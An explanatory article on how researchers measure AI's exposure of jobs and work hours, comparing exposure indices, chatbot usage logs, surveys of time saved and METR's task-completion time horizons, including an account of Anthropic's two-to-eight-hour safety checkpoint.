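*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) found these scores in policy-facing studies up to 2026, including work on Denmark and the United Kingdom, where researchers first had to match American occupations to local ones. The original paper stated its limits plainly, but Lund and colleagues complain that later users often leave those limits out.

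### What the 2026 studies changed

In November 2026, Mouchel and colleagues kept the halving test but changed nearly everything else in the method. Seven publicly downloadable models from six developers labeled 18,796 tasks for exposure to a current chatbot agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software. Each model had to split the task into two to five subtasks and base its label on the bottleneck that takes most of the time, so that a physical task would not be labeled exposed because it involves a little paperwork. The models also received news and research passages about the task, and facts about the workplace such as how much face-to-face discussion the job involves. Estimated time shares replaced the core and supplemental weights.

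The study also includes a calibrated version, which weights the seven models so that their combined scores fit recorded use of Claude as closely as possible. About half the weight went to the model with the lowest scores. This is roughly what one would expect, because about 92% of tasks had no recorded use and low scores fit those tasks best.

The table gives the number of US workers, in millions, whose occupations score above 0.5. The credit applies to tasks that would need additional software or image understanding.

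| Credit | 2023 labels (GPT-4) | New labels, uncalibrated | New labels, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The 2023 column varies more than thirteenfold. The new columns vary less because the new raters put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the middle category, depending on the model, compared with 41% in 2023.

The half-credit figure for 2023 is 28% of the workers in the data, above the 19% that Eloundou and colleagues reported. Most of this gap is probably due to the difference in raters, since the original paper based its main result on human labels and the new study uses GPT-4's.

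The count also depends on what the raters read. Without the passages, the workplace facts and the subtask instructions, the uncalibrated count at half credit was 69.0 million instead of 39.0 million. Scores for some occupations changed greatly between the 2023 labels and the calibrated index. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. It is unclear whether the new figures are right. Nobody has validated the labels against outside human judgment, and the seven models are small, so they may underrate what the largest systems can do.

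Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, dropped the assumption that a task is equally automatable everywhere. They had one language model rate 18,797 O*NET tasks from 0 to 3 for each of 124 countries, producing over 2.3 million labels. Level 0 means that technology offers no credible way to save labor on the task, and level 1 that it helps but doesn't materially reduce the labor needed. At level 2, technology can take over a nontrivial share of the task's core while people remain central, and at level 3 it can take over a large share. Levels 2 and 3 count as exposed. The technology has to be available now, which excludes unbuilt software, and it has to be good and cheap enough under the country's conditions.

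By this count, the exposed share of tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43% of task labels are "exposed" under the American labels but not under local conditions, compared with about 7% in high-income countries. The order of occupations also differs from the American one, with a typical rank correlation of 0.95 in high-income countries and 0.76 in low-income countries.

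The country labels have some outside support, because in 11 of 12 countries they predicted firms' use of technology better than fixed industry scores did. But the headline range is easy to misread. It covers robots and conventional software as well as AI, and AI is central to only about 35% of the exposed tasks at the poor end of the scale. The range also measures shares of O*NET's task list with every task weighted equally, so in South Sudan an astronomer's task counts as much as a farmer's.

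### Rankings agree better than levels

Many other indices exist, and the older ones differ widely on which occupations are most exposed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues listed the top five occupations from seven indices. Data entry keyers appear on two of the lists, and no other occupation appears on more than one. Concierges rank first in one index and genetic counselors in another. The indices' correlations with wages run from −0.56 for Frey and Osborne to +0.54 for an index by Felten and colleagues, so they differ even on whether exposed jobs pay well. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared seven indices and concluded that they "do not rank jobs similarly".

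The indices disagree partly because they cover different technologies. Frey and Osborne were writing about automation in general, while Webb's index matches tasks to the text of patents, which favors hardware. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) found that the occupations most exposed to either robots or language models are largely those least exposed to the other. Indices that deal with language models agree much more closely. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between language-model exposure scores and the index by Felten and colleagues, although that index starts from 52 human abilities rather than from tasks. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compared 11 indices over 207 occupations and found that one common dimension, roughly the general relevance of AI to mental work, accounts for 62% of the variation.

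That agreement may be less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from telling desk work from physical work, which is easy. Mouchel and colleagues tested how well the 2023 scores separate tasks people bring to Claude from tasks they do not. They measured the probability that a task with recorded use outscores one without, where 0.5 is chance. Over all tasks it was 0.77. Among tasks the 2023 labels had already marked as exposed, it fell to 0.54, so within office work the scores barely predicted which tasks people would use AI for. The new labels did somewhat better on this group, at 0.64 to 0.67.

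Exposure levels are much less reliable than rankings. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico gave the 2023 rubric and the same tasks to three newer models, and average exposure differed 3.6-fold between them. One of the researchers writes in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* that, with GPT-4 included, the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across models. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that Claude 4.5 rates accountants as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rates them as much less so.

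The widest spread comes from Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, whose current version uses models from 2026. Nine models rated 44 work activities in 25 groups of British occupations, using a threshold of only a 25% time saving. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on which model did the rating. Yet the nine rankings correlated at between 0.74 and 0.92. Running the same model again made almost no difference, but switching to another version from the same company could matter as much as switching companies. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) similarly found that its scores correlated highly with those of Eloundou and colleagues, despite using a very different prompt.

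Because the choice of rating model can change the measured level of exposure, Henseke and colleagues use only ranks in their analysis. Ranks are enough to compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones, but a capability threshold requires a level. Someone who chose the rating model after seeing the results could report that almost no jobs in Britain are highly exposed, or that more than a third are.

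Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that models may over- or underestimate their own abilities, and that their ratings may reflect what people commonly write about AI and jobs, since models learn from that writing. Using several raters shows how much they disagree, but if they all share a bias, the average has it too. Human raters have limitations too. Those in the 2023 study knew language models well but mostly did not know which occupations the activities belonged to.

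### Splitting tasks and choosing the list

Each line in O*NET's task list counts as one task, so the share of tasks AI can do depends on how the list divides the work. In the 100-worker example, AI can do 12 of the 20 tasks, or 60%. One of them is the care workers' record keeping. If the list had separate lines for writing up visits, updating charts and filing forms, AI could do 14 of 22 tasks, or 64%, with no change in the AI or in anybody's work. Splitting one of the care workers' tasks that AI can't do into three would instead lower the share to 12 of 22, or 55%.

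In general, if AI can do *a* of *n* tasks, splitting one of those into *k* gives:

new share = (*a* + *k* − 1) ÷ (*n* + *k* − 1)

This approaches 100% as *k* grows. Breaking record keeping into 20 lines would raise the share to 31 of 39, or 79%. Merging tasks can lower the share. If the clerks' five tasks became one line called "office work", AI could do 8 of 16 tasks, or 50%. Averaging within each occupation first, as Eloundou and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem. If we score each occupation separately and weight the scores by number of workers, splitting record keeping into three still raises the total from 60% to 69%, because the care workers are half the workforce. Weighting tasks by time solves the problem, because the three pieces together take no longer than the original task.

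The number of tasks can change even if nobody splits them on purpose. Lund and colleagues count twelve quarterly updates of O*NET since 2023, in which tasks were added, removed or re-rated. A threshold that counts tasks therefore needs to specify the release as well as the database.

Lines can also be too broad for a single label. One O*NET work activity, executing sales or other financial transactions, covers both the casino cashier who cashes a customer's check in person and the online merchant who emails a confirmation, so any single label will be wrong for one of them. O*NET also has no separate category for data workers, the people whose labor goes into training AI systems, as Lund and colleagues point out.

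The most serious objection to counting tasks is that a job may involve more than the tasks on its list. Eloundou and colleagues raised this about their own analysis. They noted that some skills are missing from the lists, that some tasks have to follow others, and that if lists describe most work badly, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". In the study by Yin and colleagues, the models' results differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues take this as a sign that task lists fit such jobs poorly, which seems plausible, though vague descriptions could have the same effect. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues add that the lists describe work as firms organize it now. A firm that reorganizes around AI may no longer need a task at all, so workers aren't safe just because their tasks are labeled as ones AI can't do.

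### Shares of chatbot conversations

AI companies can also count tasks from their own logs. For the Anthropic Economic Index, software matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks and sorts them by how much the user delegates. This avoids guessing what AI could do, but a share of conversations is not a share of work. Conversation shares always add up to 100%, so they would look the same if everybody used Claude twice as much. They also don't measure how much of a job is done outside these conversations.

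Steele and Cruz used 1.9 million Claude queries from one week in August 2025. The average occupation accounted for 0.14% of the queries, the median for less than 0.01%, and the largest for 14%. About 85% of tasks had no queries at all. These shares measure how people used Claude, not how much of each job AI can do. About 70% of the queries sent through Anthropic's interface for software developers delegated the task largely or entirely to Claude. Readers are more likely to misinterpret this figure as the share of work that AI has automated, but it covers only the queries these users chose to send.

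Counting the tasks that appear in the logs comes closer to a task count than counting conversations does, but the result is still easy to misread. Steele and Cruz cite a 2025 Anthropic study that found Claude was used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of US occupations. A task can appear in the logs even if only a small minority of people in the occupation use Claude for it. In Anthropic's 2026 measure, a feasible task needs only 100 observations to count, about 0.0025% of traffic.

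Converting logs into a percentage of work requires assumptions that can't be derived from the logs. Steele and Cruz sorted tasks by number of queries and assumed that AI could do 80% of each task in the group with the most queries, 70%, 60% and 50% in the next three groups, and 5% of each task with no queries. They cut the figure to 40% for teaching, counseling and scholarly writing, where users mostly wanted help rather than a finished product. With these assumptions, the Claude data gave an average exposure of 14.5% per occupation. Assuming 10% instead of 5% for tasks with no queries would have raised the average by about four percentage points.

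## Counting hours of work

Weighting tasks by time avoids the splitting problem, but it requires a time share for every task, which neither O*NET nor any other survey has collected. The American Time Use Survey is too coarse to separate one work task from another, and asking each worker about thousands of tasks is impractical. Bick and colleagues instead showed each worker the ten most important activities in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. That measures how widely people use AI, but not how many hours each activity takes.

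### How to estimate a time share

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated time shares for nearly 18,000 tasks in 876 occupations. They started from a simple equation:

hours per day on a task = times per day × hours each time

The first factor comes from O*NET's frequency ratings. The researchers counted "hourly or more" as seven times a day, "several times daily" as two and "daily" as one, used fractions for anything rarer, and averaged over the workers surveyed. Bouquet and Sheffi's shares are based on frequency alone, so a short phone call counts as much as a long analysis if people do both equally often.

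The second factor, duration, was harder to estimate. When the researchers asked a language model for durations directly, the answers often added up to more hours than people work. So for every pair of tasks in an occupation, they asked GPT-5.2 the easier question of which task takes longer to do once. They discarded undecided or low-confidence answers and ranked the tasks using the remaining comparisons.

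To convert the ranking into minutes, they used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values that satisfy a set of linear constraints. The tasks must add up to seven hours a day, which leaves an hour of the usual eight for lunch, breaks and unlisted work. Each task must also take longer than the next one in the ranking by some minimum gap. Many sets of durations can meet these constraints, so they used the one with the largest difference between the longest task and the shortest.

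A hypothetical office worker shows how much these choices can matter. The worker answers calls seven times a day, updates records twice and writes one report. Each call takes the least time and the report takes the most. With a minimum gap of half an hour, the program gives the report six hours, the records one hour and the calls none, because any time spent on calls would narrow the difference that the objective is meant to widen. The researchers also tried an objective that makes the smallest daily total as large as possible, which would give each task a third of the day here. With a minimum gap of an hour and a half, the two objectives give much closer results: the first gives four hours to the report, three to the records and none to the calls, and the second gives 3.1, 3.2 and 0.7 hours.

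In the real data, the choice of objective made little difference to the exposure results, but part of that stability comes from the assumed gaps and not from anything known about the work. The gaps left so little room that in 64% of occupations no solution satisfied every constraint, and the researchers had to drop some of the rankings.

To check the rankings, the researchers also asked 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations, including lawyers, software developers and secretaries, which tasks take longer. The estimated order matched the workers' combined order with a Kendall correlation of 0.50 to 0.66, meaning roughly 75% to 83% of task pairs were in the same order. Individual workers agreed with the combined order about as well. This is decent support for the ranking, but the researchers didn't ask how many minutes each task takes, so the time shares remain untested.

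The estimates also have a rank correlation of 0.55 with the time shares that Tamkin and McCrory got by asking a language model directly. The researchers chose their confidence cutoff partly because it improved the match with Tamkin and McCrory's data, so the correlation is weaker support than it seems.

### What changes when hours replace tasks

The massage therapists mentioned earlier, who fall from 44% of tasks to 16% of time, are fairly typical. Forest and conservation workers fall from 29% to about 4%, because AI can help tally trees but not cut them down. Actuaries rise from 37% to 89%. Most of their listed tasks are things like negotiating contract terms or testifying before public agencies, but by these estimates they spend most of their day on statistics and premiums.

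Counting hours generally lowers exposure for most occupations and raises it for the most exposed ones. It also replaces 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Nine of the 11 that drop out are clerical or customer service jobs, such as travel agents and bookkeeping clerks, whose exposed tasks tend to be quick. The new 11 include actuaries, statisticians, economists and creative writers. The 25 least exposed occupations stay the same.

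The correction matters in practice because journalists and government reports have relied on the older ranking. A retraining program for the 25 "most exposed" occupations would reach substantially different people depending on the weights. Bick and colleagues give a separate reason to doubt the high scores of clerical jobs. The 2023 exposure scores would predict that 54% of receptionists use generative AI at work, but only 8% do. Bick and colleagues suggest confidentiality rules and limited technical skills as possible reasons, neither of which depends on how long the tasks take.

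### McKinsey's 57%

The best-known count of hours comes from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025), in *Agents, robots, and us*, estimate that existing technology could in theory automate 57% of US work hours. They divided about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities, judged the level of human ability each activity requires, and compared that with what machines can do.

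Of the 57%, "agents" account for 44 percentage points and "robots" for 13. An agent here is any technology that does nonphysical work, whether or not it uses AI, and a robot is any machine that does physical work. Since 65% of hours require only nonphysical abilities, agents could cover about two-thirds of those hours, and robots a little over a third of the rest.

Several assumptions raise or lower the figure:

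- It counts technology that has worked only in a laboratory.
- It ignores whether automation would be cheaper than paying people.
- It covers paid work only.
- It comes from the more cautious of two sets of expert estimates. The other set gives 65%.

Both sets describe technology in 2024, so the eight-point gap between them reflects a disagreement about what machines could do that year. Software has improved a great deal since then, so the 44% is probably too low now.

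Yee and colleagues say that their figure is not a forecast of job losses and that adoption may take decades. They also expect people to guide and check even work that machines do from start to finish. Some of that supervision would be new work, which a list of today's activities can't include.

### Hours AI could take over and hours it saves

The hours AI actually saves are a small fraction of this. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog reports in *Does generative AI save time at work?* that workers used generative AI during 6.3% of US work hours in the second quarter of 2026. In the underlying series, Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the hours saved were 2.2% of the total, up from 1.4% in late 2024. So an hour of work with AI saves roughly 20 minutes, and agents could in theory take over about 20 times as many hours as AI saves.

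These figures can all be right. An hour counts toward McKinsey's total if a machine could do the activity, even if nobody has bought the machine. It counts as saved only if a worker would have needed that extra hour to do the same work without AI. Quoting 57% as the time AI "saves", or 2.2% as the limit of what it can do, confuses the two measures.

The hours saved also vary widely around the average. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers, between June and August 2026. In the survey, 55% of workers didn't use AI regularly for their job. A third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. Just 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, and this group accounted for over half of the hours saved.

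The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that, in a March 2026 household survey, 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, and 70% of those had used it in the past week. Only these recent users, about 39% of all workers, answered the question about time. The right-hand column below converts their answers into shares of all workers.

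| Extra hours the work would have needed without AI | Workers who used AI in the past week | All workers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hours (AI added time) | 3% | 1% |
| None | 10% | 4% |
| Less than 1 | 25% | 10% |
| 1 to 2 | 31% | 12% |
| 3 to 4 | 15% | 6% |
| More than 4 | 15% | 6% |

If these are hours per week and the top group saved an average of six, savings across the whole workforce come to about 1.9% of a 40-hour week. If the top group averaged ten, the figure is 2.5%. Both are close to the other survey's 2.2%, which is reassuring, but they depend heavily on a small group whose savings nobody measured exactly.

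The Northeastern University survey by Lazer and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this. It puts the share of workers saving at least eight hours a week at 9%, while the Census survey puts the share saving more than four at only about 6%. Part of the gap may be due to the months between the surveys or to different questions. The Northeastern respondents also came from online panels rather than a random sample, and people who answer surveys online may well use AI more than others do. The finding that savings are concentrated in a small group is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

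CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (2026) reported that 55% of workers use AI and that about a third "of those" save one to two hours. But the third is a share of only those who had used AI in the past week. Workers who save one to two hours make up about 22% of everyone who uses AI at work and 12% of all workers.

### Why a task is rarely all or nothing

A count of hours usually includes all of a task's time or none of it, depending on whether AI can do the task. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that firms will often do better to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people, because accuracy becomes increasingly expensive. AI models improve with more data, larger size and more computing power, but each improvement costs more than the last, so getting from good to nearly perfect can cost many times as much as getting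 to good.

Suppose a firm spends $1,000 a week on people who inspect parts. An AI system that handles 80% of the work costs $300 a week, one that handles 95% costs $600, and one that handles all of it costs $1,500. The table uses invented numbers to show each firm's total weekly cost for AI and remaining labor.

| Share of the task AI handles | One firm pays for the AI | 5 firms share the cost | 20 firms share the cost |
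|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 80% | $500 | $260 | $215 |
| 95% | $650 | $170 | $80 |
| 100% | $1,500 | $300 | $75 |

A firm on its own should stop at 80% automation, even though full automation is technically possible. If five firms share the cost, the best choice is 95%, and if twenty share it, full automation is best by a small margin.

Li and colleagues applied a much more detailed version of this reasoning to 420 computer vision tasks (tasks where software interprets images). They asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate the work has to be, and estimated how much human time an AI saves at each level of accuracy. For firms that build their own systems, automation is worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for the visual work, and most of that saving comes from partial automation.

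They conclude that partial automation is often the long-run outcome and not just a stage on the way to full automation. This may be too strong for language models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell the same model to millions of customers, which is closer to the right-hand column of the table than to the left. The paper also finds that sharing the cost widely makes many more tasks worth automating, and that firms that adopt AI then leave only a small part of the task to people. The claim that "can AI do it?" has no single answer for most tasks seems more robust. A count of hours should therefore multiply each task's time share by the fraction of that time AI would save.

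Workers' reports also suggest that AI usually does only part of a task. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, covered ten common tasks such as analyzing data and maintaining records. Even in software design, where AI does the most, only 10% of the workers who do that task said AI handles all or nearly all of it. Workers saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of those where it did most or all.

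### Checking time

In the same survey, about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Some workers may have done more of the task or done it better, but checking and correcting may also have added time.

Suppose that a task takes *T* minutes by hand, checking AI's attempt takes *c* minutes, and the attempt is good enough with probability *p*. If the worker catches every failure and then redoes the task from scratch, the expected time is:

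time with AI = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

AI saves time only if *c*, the time needed to check its output, is less than *p* × *T*, the chance that the output is right multiplied by the time the task takes without AI. Suppose AI gets a 60-minute memo right 60% of the time, and the worker rewrites it from scratch when it is wrong. With a ten-minute check, the memo takes 34 minutes on average. With a 40-minute check, it takes 64 minutes, which is longer than writing it without AI. An estimate that counts the full hour as saved is too high in both cases.

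Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* puts the loss at 37% of the time saved. Quartz reports that the figure comes from a survey of 3,200 employees in North America, Europe and Asia, only 14% of whom said they consistently got a net benefit from AI. Workday has an interest in the subject because it sells software to employers, but another survey found something similar. According to the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, AI users said they saved about 11 hours a week and spent more than six checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If they hadn't already subtracted that time from the 11 hours, the net saving was under five hours.

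A company that wants an impressive figure can report the time AI saved without subtracting the time spent checking its output. The Census question is better because respondents estimate how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI, so a careful respondent would already have allowed for the checking. It is unclear how many respondents are that careful.

### Other ways to misread hours

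All of these savings are self-reported. Few people time themselves doing the same job with and without AI, so they have to guess how long the work would have taken without it. The results also depend on who runs the survey. OpenAI surveyed 9,000 workers at 100 companies and found that its products save 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8% to 12% of an eight-hour day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025). The nationally representative figure of 2.2% works out to roughly 5% to 6% for people who used AI in the past week. According to Futurism, an earlier academic study of 25,000 workers found savings of only 3% for users. A survey of a company's own customers probably reaches people who get more out of the product than most.

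Some of the hours "saved" are hours that nobody would have worked. Allwork.Space's *OpenAI Says AI Is Saving Workers an Hour a Day* (2025) reports that 75% of workers in OpenAI's survey said AI let them complete tasks they previously couldn't. Suppose an employee uses AI to make an illustrated meeting summary in ten minutes, and making it by hand would have taken five hours. Compared with doing it by hand, AI saved almost five hours. But no employer would have paid for five hours of that work, so AI has replaced no labor and the employee has worked ten minutes more. The summary may still be useful, but its value has little to do with the five hours.

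Even real time savings don't necessarily shorten the working day. The Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* cites research in which workers moved the time they saved to new assignments. In the Northeastern survey, 66% of those who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI also said their employer now expected more work from them, compared with 25% where only a few colleagues used it. A threshold that refers to hours "automated" should specify whether people must stop working those hours or only become free to do something else.

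Finally, a count of hours gives routine hours the same weight as decisive ones. An AI that did all of an actuary's exposed tasks would cover 89% of the working time, but the insurer would have little use for the calculated premium if nobody could agree on the contract. Lazer and colleagues partly adjusted for this by valuing saved hours at household income, and found that 10% of workers then account for 68% of the total. This method still gives all of one person's hours the same value. If a research team spends one hour choosing an experiment and 20 hours running it, an AI that can only run experiments would cover 95% of the team's hours, but all 20 hours could be wasted if the team chose the wrong experiment.

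## Measuring the length of task an AI can finish

Time horizons are also expressed in hours, but these hours measure how difficult a task is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the horizons of leading models, usually at a 50% success rate. When a model succeeds at a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. A model could also have a one-week horizon on a kind of task that almost nobody does.

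### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. Skilled people do the tasks. METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. If METR has no reliable times, it may use an expert's estimate.
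2. The AI attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve for each model that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of human time. The step from one hour to two therefore counts the same as the step from ten to twenty.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

We can write the curve as:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₁₀(*H* ÷ *T*)

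Here *p* is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time *T*, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is the steepness of the curve. When *T* equals *H*, the right side is zero, so *p* is 50%. Each tenfold increase in task length lowers the left side, called the log-odds, by *b*.

A model with a 50% success rate can have very uneven results across tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

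### What happens at 80% success

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 at both success rates: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, but only 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a *b* of about 1.88, which is enough to calculate the rest of the curve.

| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
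| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

The last two rows are rough extrapolations. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If one task in 100 is faulty, even a perfect AI can't score above 99%.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is an arbitrary level and that a chart based on it "does not address reliable performance". METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a good answer for a forecaster who wants to know how fast AI is improving, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a model has crossed an eight-hour threshold, because its horizon could be far above eight hours at 50% and far below at 80%.

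### The November 2026 results

By early 2026, METR's suite had too few very long tasks to measure the best models precisely. Cotra, who now works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, so it grows about tenfold in a year. At METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months, it would have grown a little over threefold.

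Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization, but they did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

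The 27-hour figure is uncertain because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. There are also too few judgment tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

### The flatter curve for text-based work

Mertens and colleagues also asked how long each task takes a person. They fitted the same type of curve to more than 60,000 evaluations and report that it was much flatter than METR's. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long.

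The table compares GPT-5 on METR's tasks with the average of the 41 models in the survey, using the two fitted curves.

| Human time | GPT-5 on METR's tasks | 41 models on text-based work |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 69% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 23% | 57% |
| 100 hours | 4% | 50% |

Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a "crashing wave" because, as AI improves, it goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length. They call the flat pattern a "rising tide" because success improves at all lengths together. In the survey, newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks.

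Measurement could explain part of the difference in steepness, but probably not most of it. The survey has no tasks as short as typing a single command, but removing the shortest tasks from METR's 2025 data only reduced *b* from 1.08 to 0.99, still far above the survey's 0.27. (These values combine many models, which makes the curve flatter than GPT-5's alone.) Errors in workers' estimates of task length would also flatten the curve, but to explain the difference, a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5, which is implausible.

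The kind of work is a better explanation. A single bug can make a whole program fail, and a longer program has more places for one, whereas a management plan with a weak paragraph can still be usable. In the survey, longer tasks clearly lowered success in engineering and computing but had no detectable effect in about half of the job families.

The survey's format may also have helped the models with long tasks. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and models had to answer in no more than 700 words. They never had to find the right files, use other software or go back and forth with a colleague, all steps where mistakes can accumulate in a long project. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit could instead have hurt the models on long tasks, but most answers were well below it.

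A flat curve makes the doubling time a poor guide to progress. For the best models in the survey, the horizon doubled every 2.7 months, compared with METR's 3.6 months. But on a curve this flat, raising the success rate from 60% to 62% doubles the horizon. On GPT-5's curve, success at the old horizon must rise from 50% to about 64% to double it. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to forecast the success rate. If progress continues at the pace they observed, they expect AI to complete most of these tasks at minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

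They consider this a fast scenario, since computing power may not keep growing as it has. But their data end in the third quarter of 2025 and can't show whether progress has since sped up. Either way, a forecaster who used only METR's curve would expect long tasks to remain safe from automation until AI suddenly became able to do them, while the survey suggests AI could already do many of them, though unreliably.

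### From 27 hours to a percentage of work

Suppose someone wants to convert a 27-hour horizon into a share of working hours. The calculation is:

share of work = sum over task lengths of (share of hours spent on tasks of that length × chance of success)

This gives partial credit for the chance of success, so it is an expected share. It does not identify which tasks an employer could safely hand over. In the table, the AI has a 27-hour horizon and the same steepness as GPT-5. The two firms are invented.

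| Task length | AI's chance of success | Firm A's hours | Firm B's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 60% | 10% |
| 8 hours | 73% | 30% | 20% |
| 40 hours | 42% | 10% | 30% |
| 320 hours | 12% | 0% | 40% |
| Expected share of work | | 82% | 41% |

The same AI can do twice as much of firm A's work as of firm B's, so the conversion depends on how working time divides among tasks of different lengths. Nobody knows this division well for the whole economy. Most tasks in the survey by Mertens and colleagues take between one and ten hours, with averages ranging from 1.3 hours in healthcare support to 21 hours in architecture and engineering. But the survey leaves out purely physical work and counts daily and yearly tasks equally. The durations that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated cover more of the economy but remain untested.

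It is also unclear where one task ends and the next begins. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a manager could easily divide them among many people. Many real projects are harder to classify. A lawyer's six-month case could count as one long task or hundreds of short ones, so a large part of the lawyer's year could belong at either the top or the bottom of the table.

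Even with a perfect breakdown of working time, we wouldn't know how likely an AI is to succeed. METR gives three reasons why an AI with an eight-hour horizon couldn't automate all jobs. The people it timed were new to each project, so they took longer than an experienced employee would. The tasks are mostly in software, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve working with other people and toward goals that no program can score.

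Data from inside AI companies suggest that the difference is large. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, whereas an AI with a 27-hour horizon and GPT-5's steepness should complete about 86% of three-hour tasks. Results also varied widely by type of work: the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

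Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80% success. For OpenAI, Naam's estimate based on METR's data is roughly nine hours, 33 times the company's internal horizon of about 16 minutes. For Google, the estimate is roughly six hours, 41 times the internal horizon of about 9 minutes.

The exact multiples are uncertain because Naam derived the METR-based figures from the models' scores on a general index of AI ability, and because some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth were, no AI could reach 80%. But OpenAI's 46% does not depend on Naam's conversion, and it shows that a horizon measured on well-specified tasks can badly overstate how well AI will do on real tasks, even within AI research.

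### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

A safety policy can use task length without converting it into a share of work. In October 2024, Anthropic added a checkpoint to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models need stronger safeguards. A model would reach the checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and speed up its preparations, but stronger safeguards would not be triggered automatically.

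Task length suits this purpose fairly well because testers can measure it before a model's release and an early warning doesn't need to be exact. But AI passed through the range quickly. GPT-5's 50% horizon was just above two hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours in February 2026. At 80% success, GPT-5 was still far below the range, so a company could have reported either result unless the policy fixed the success rate.

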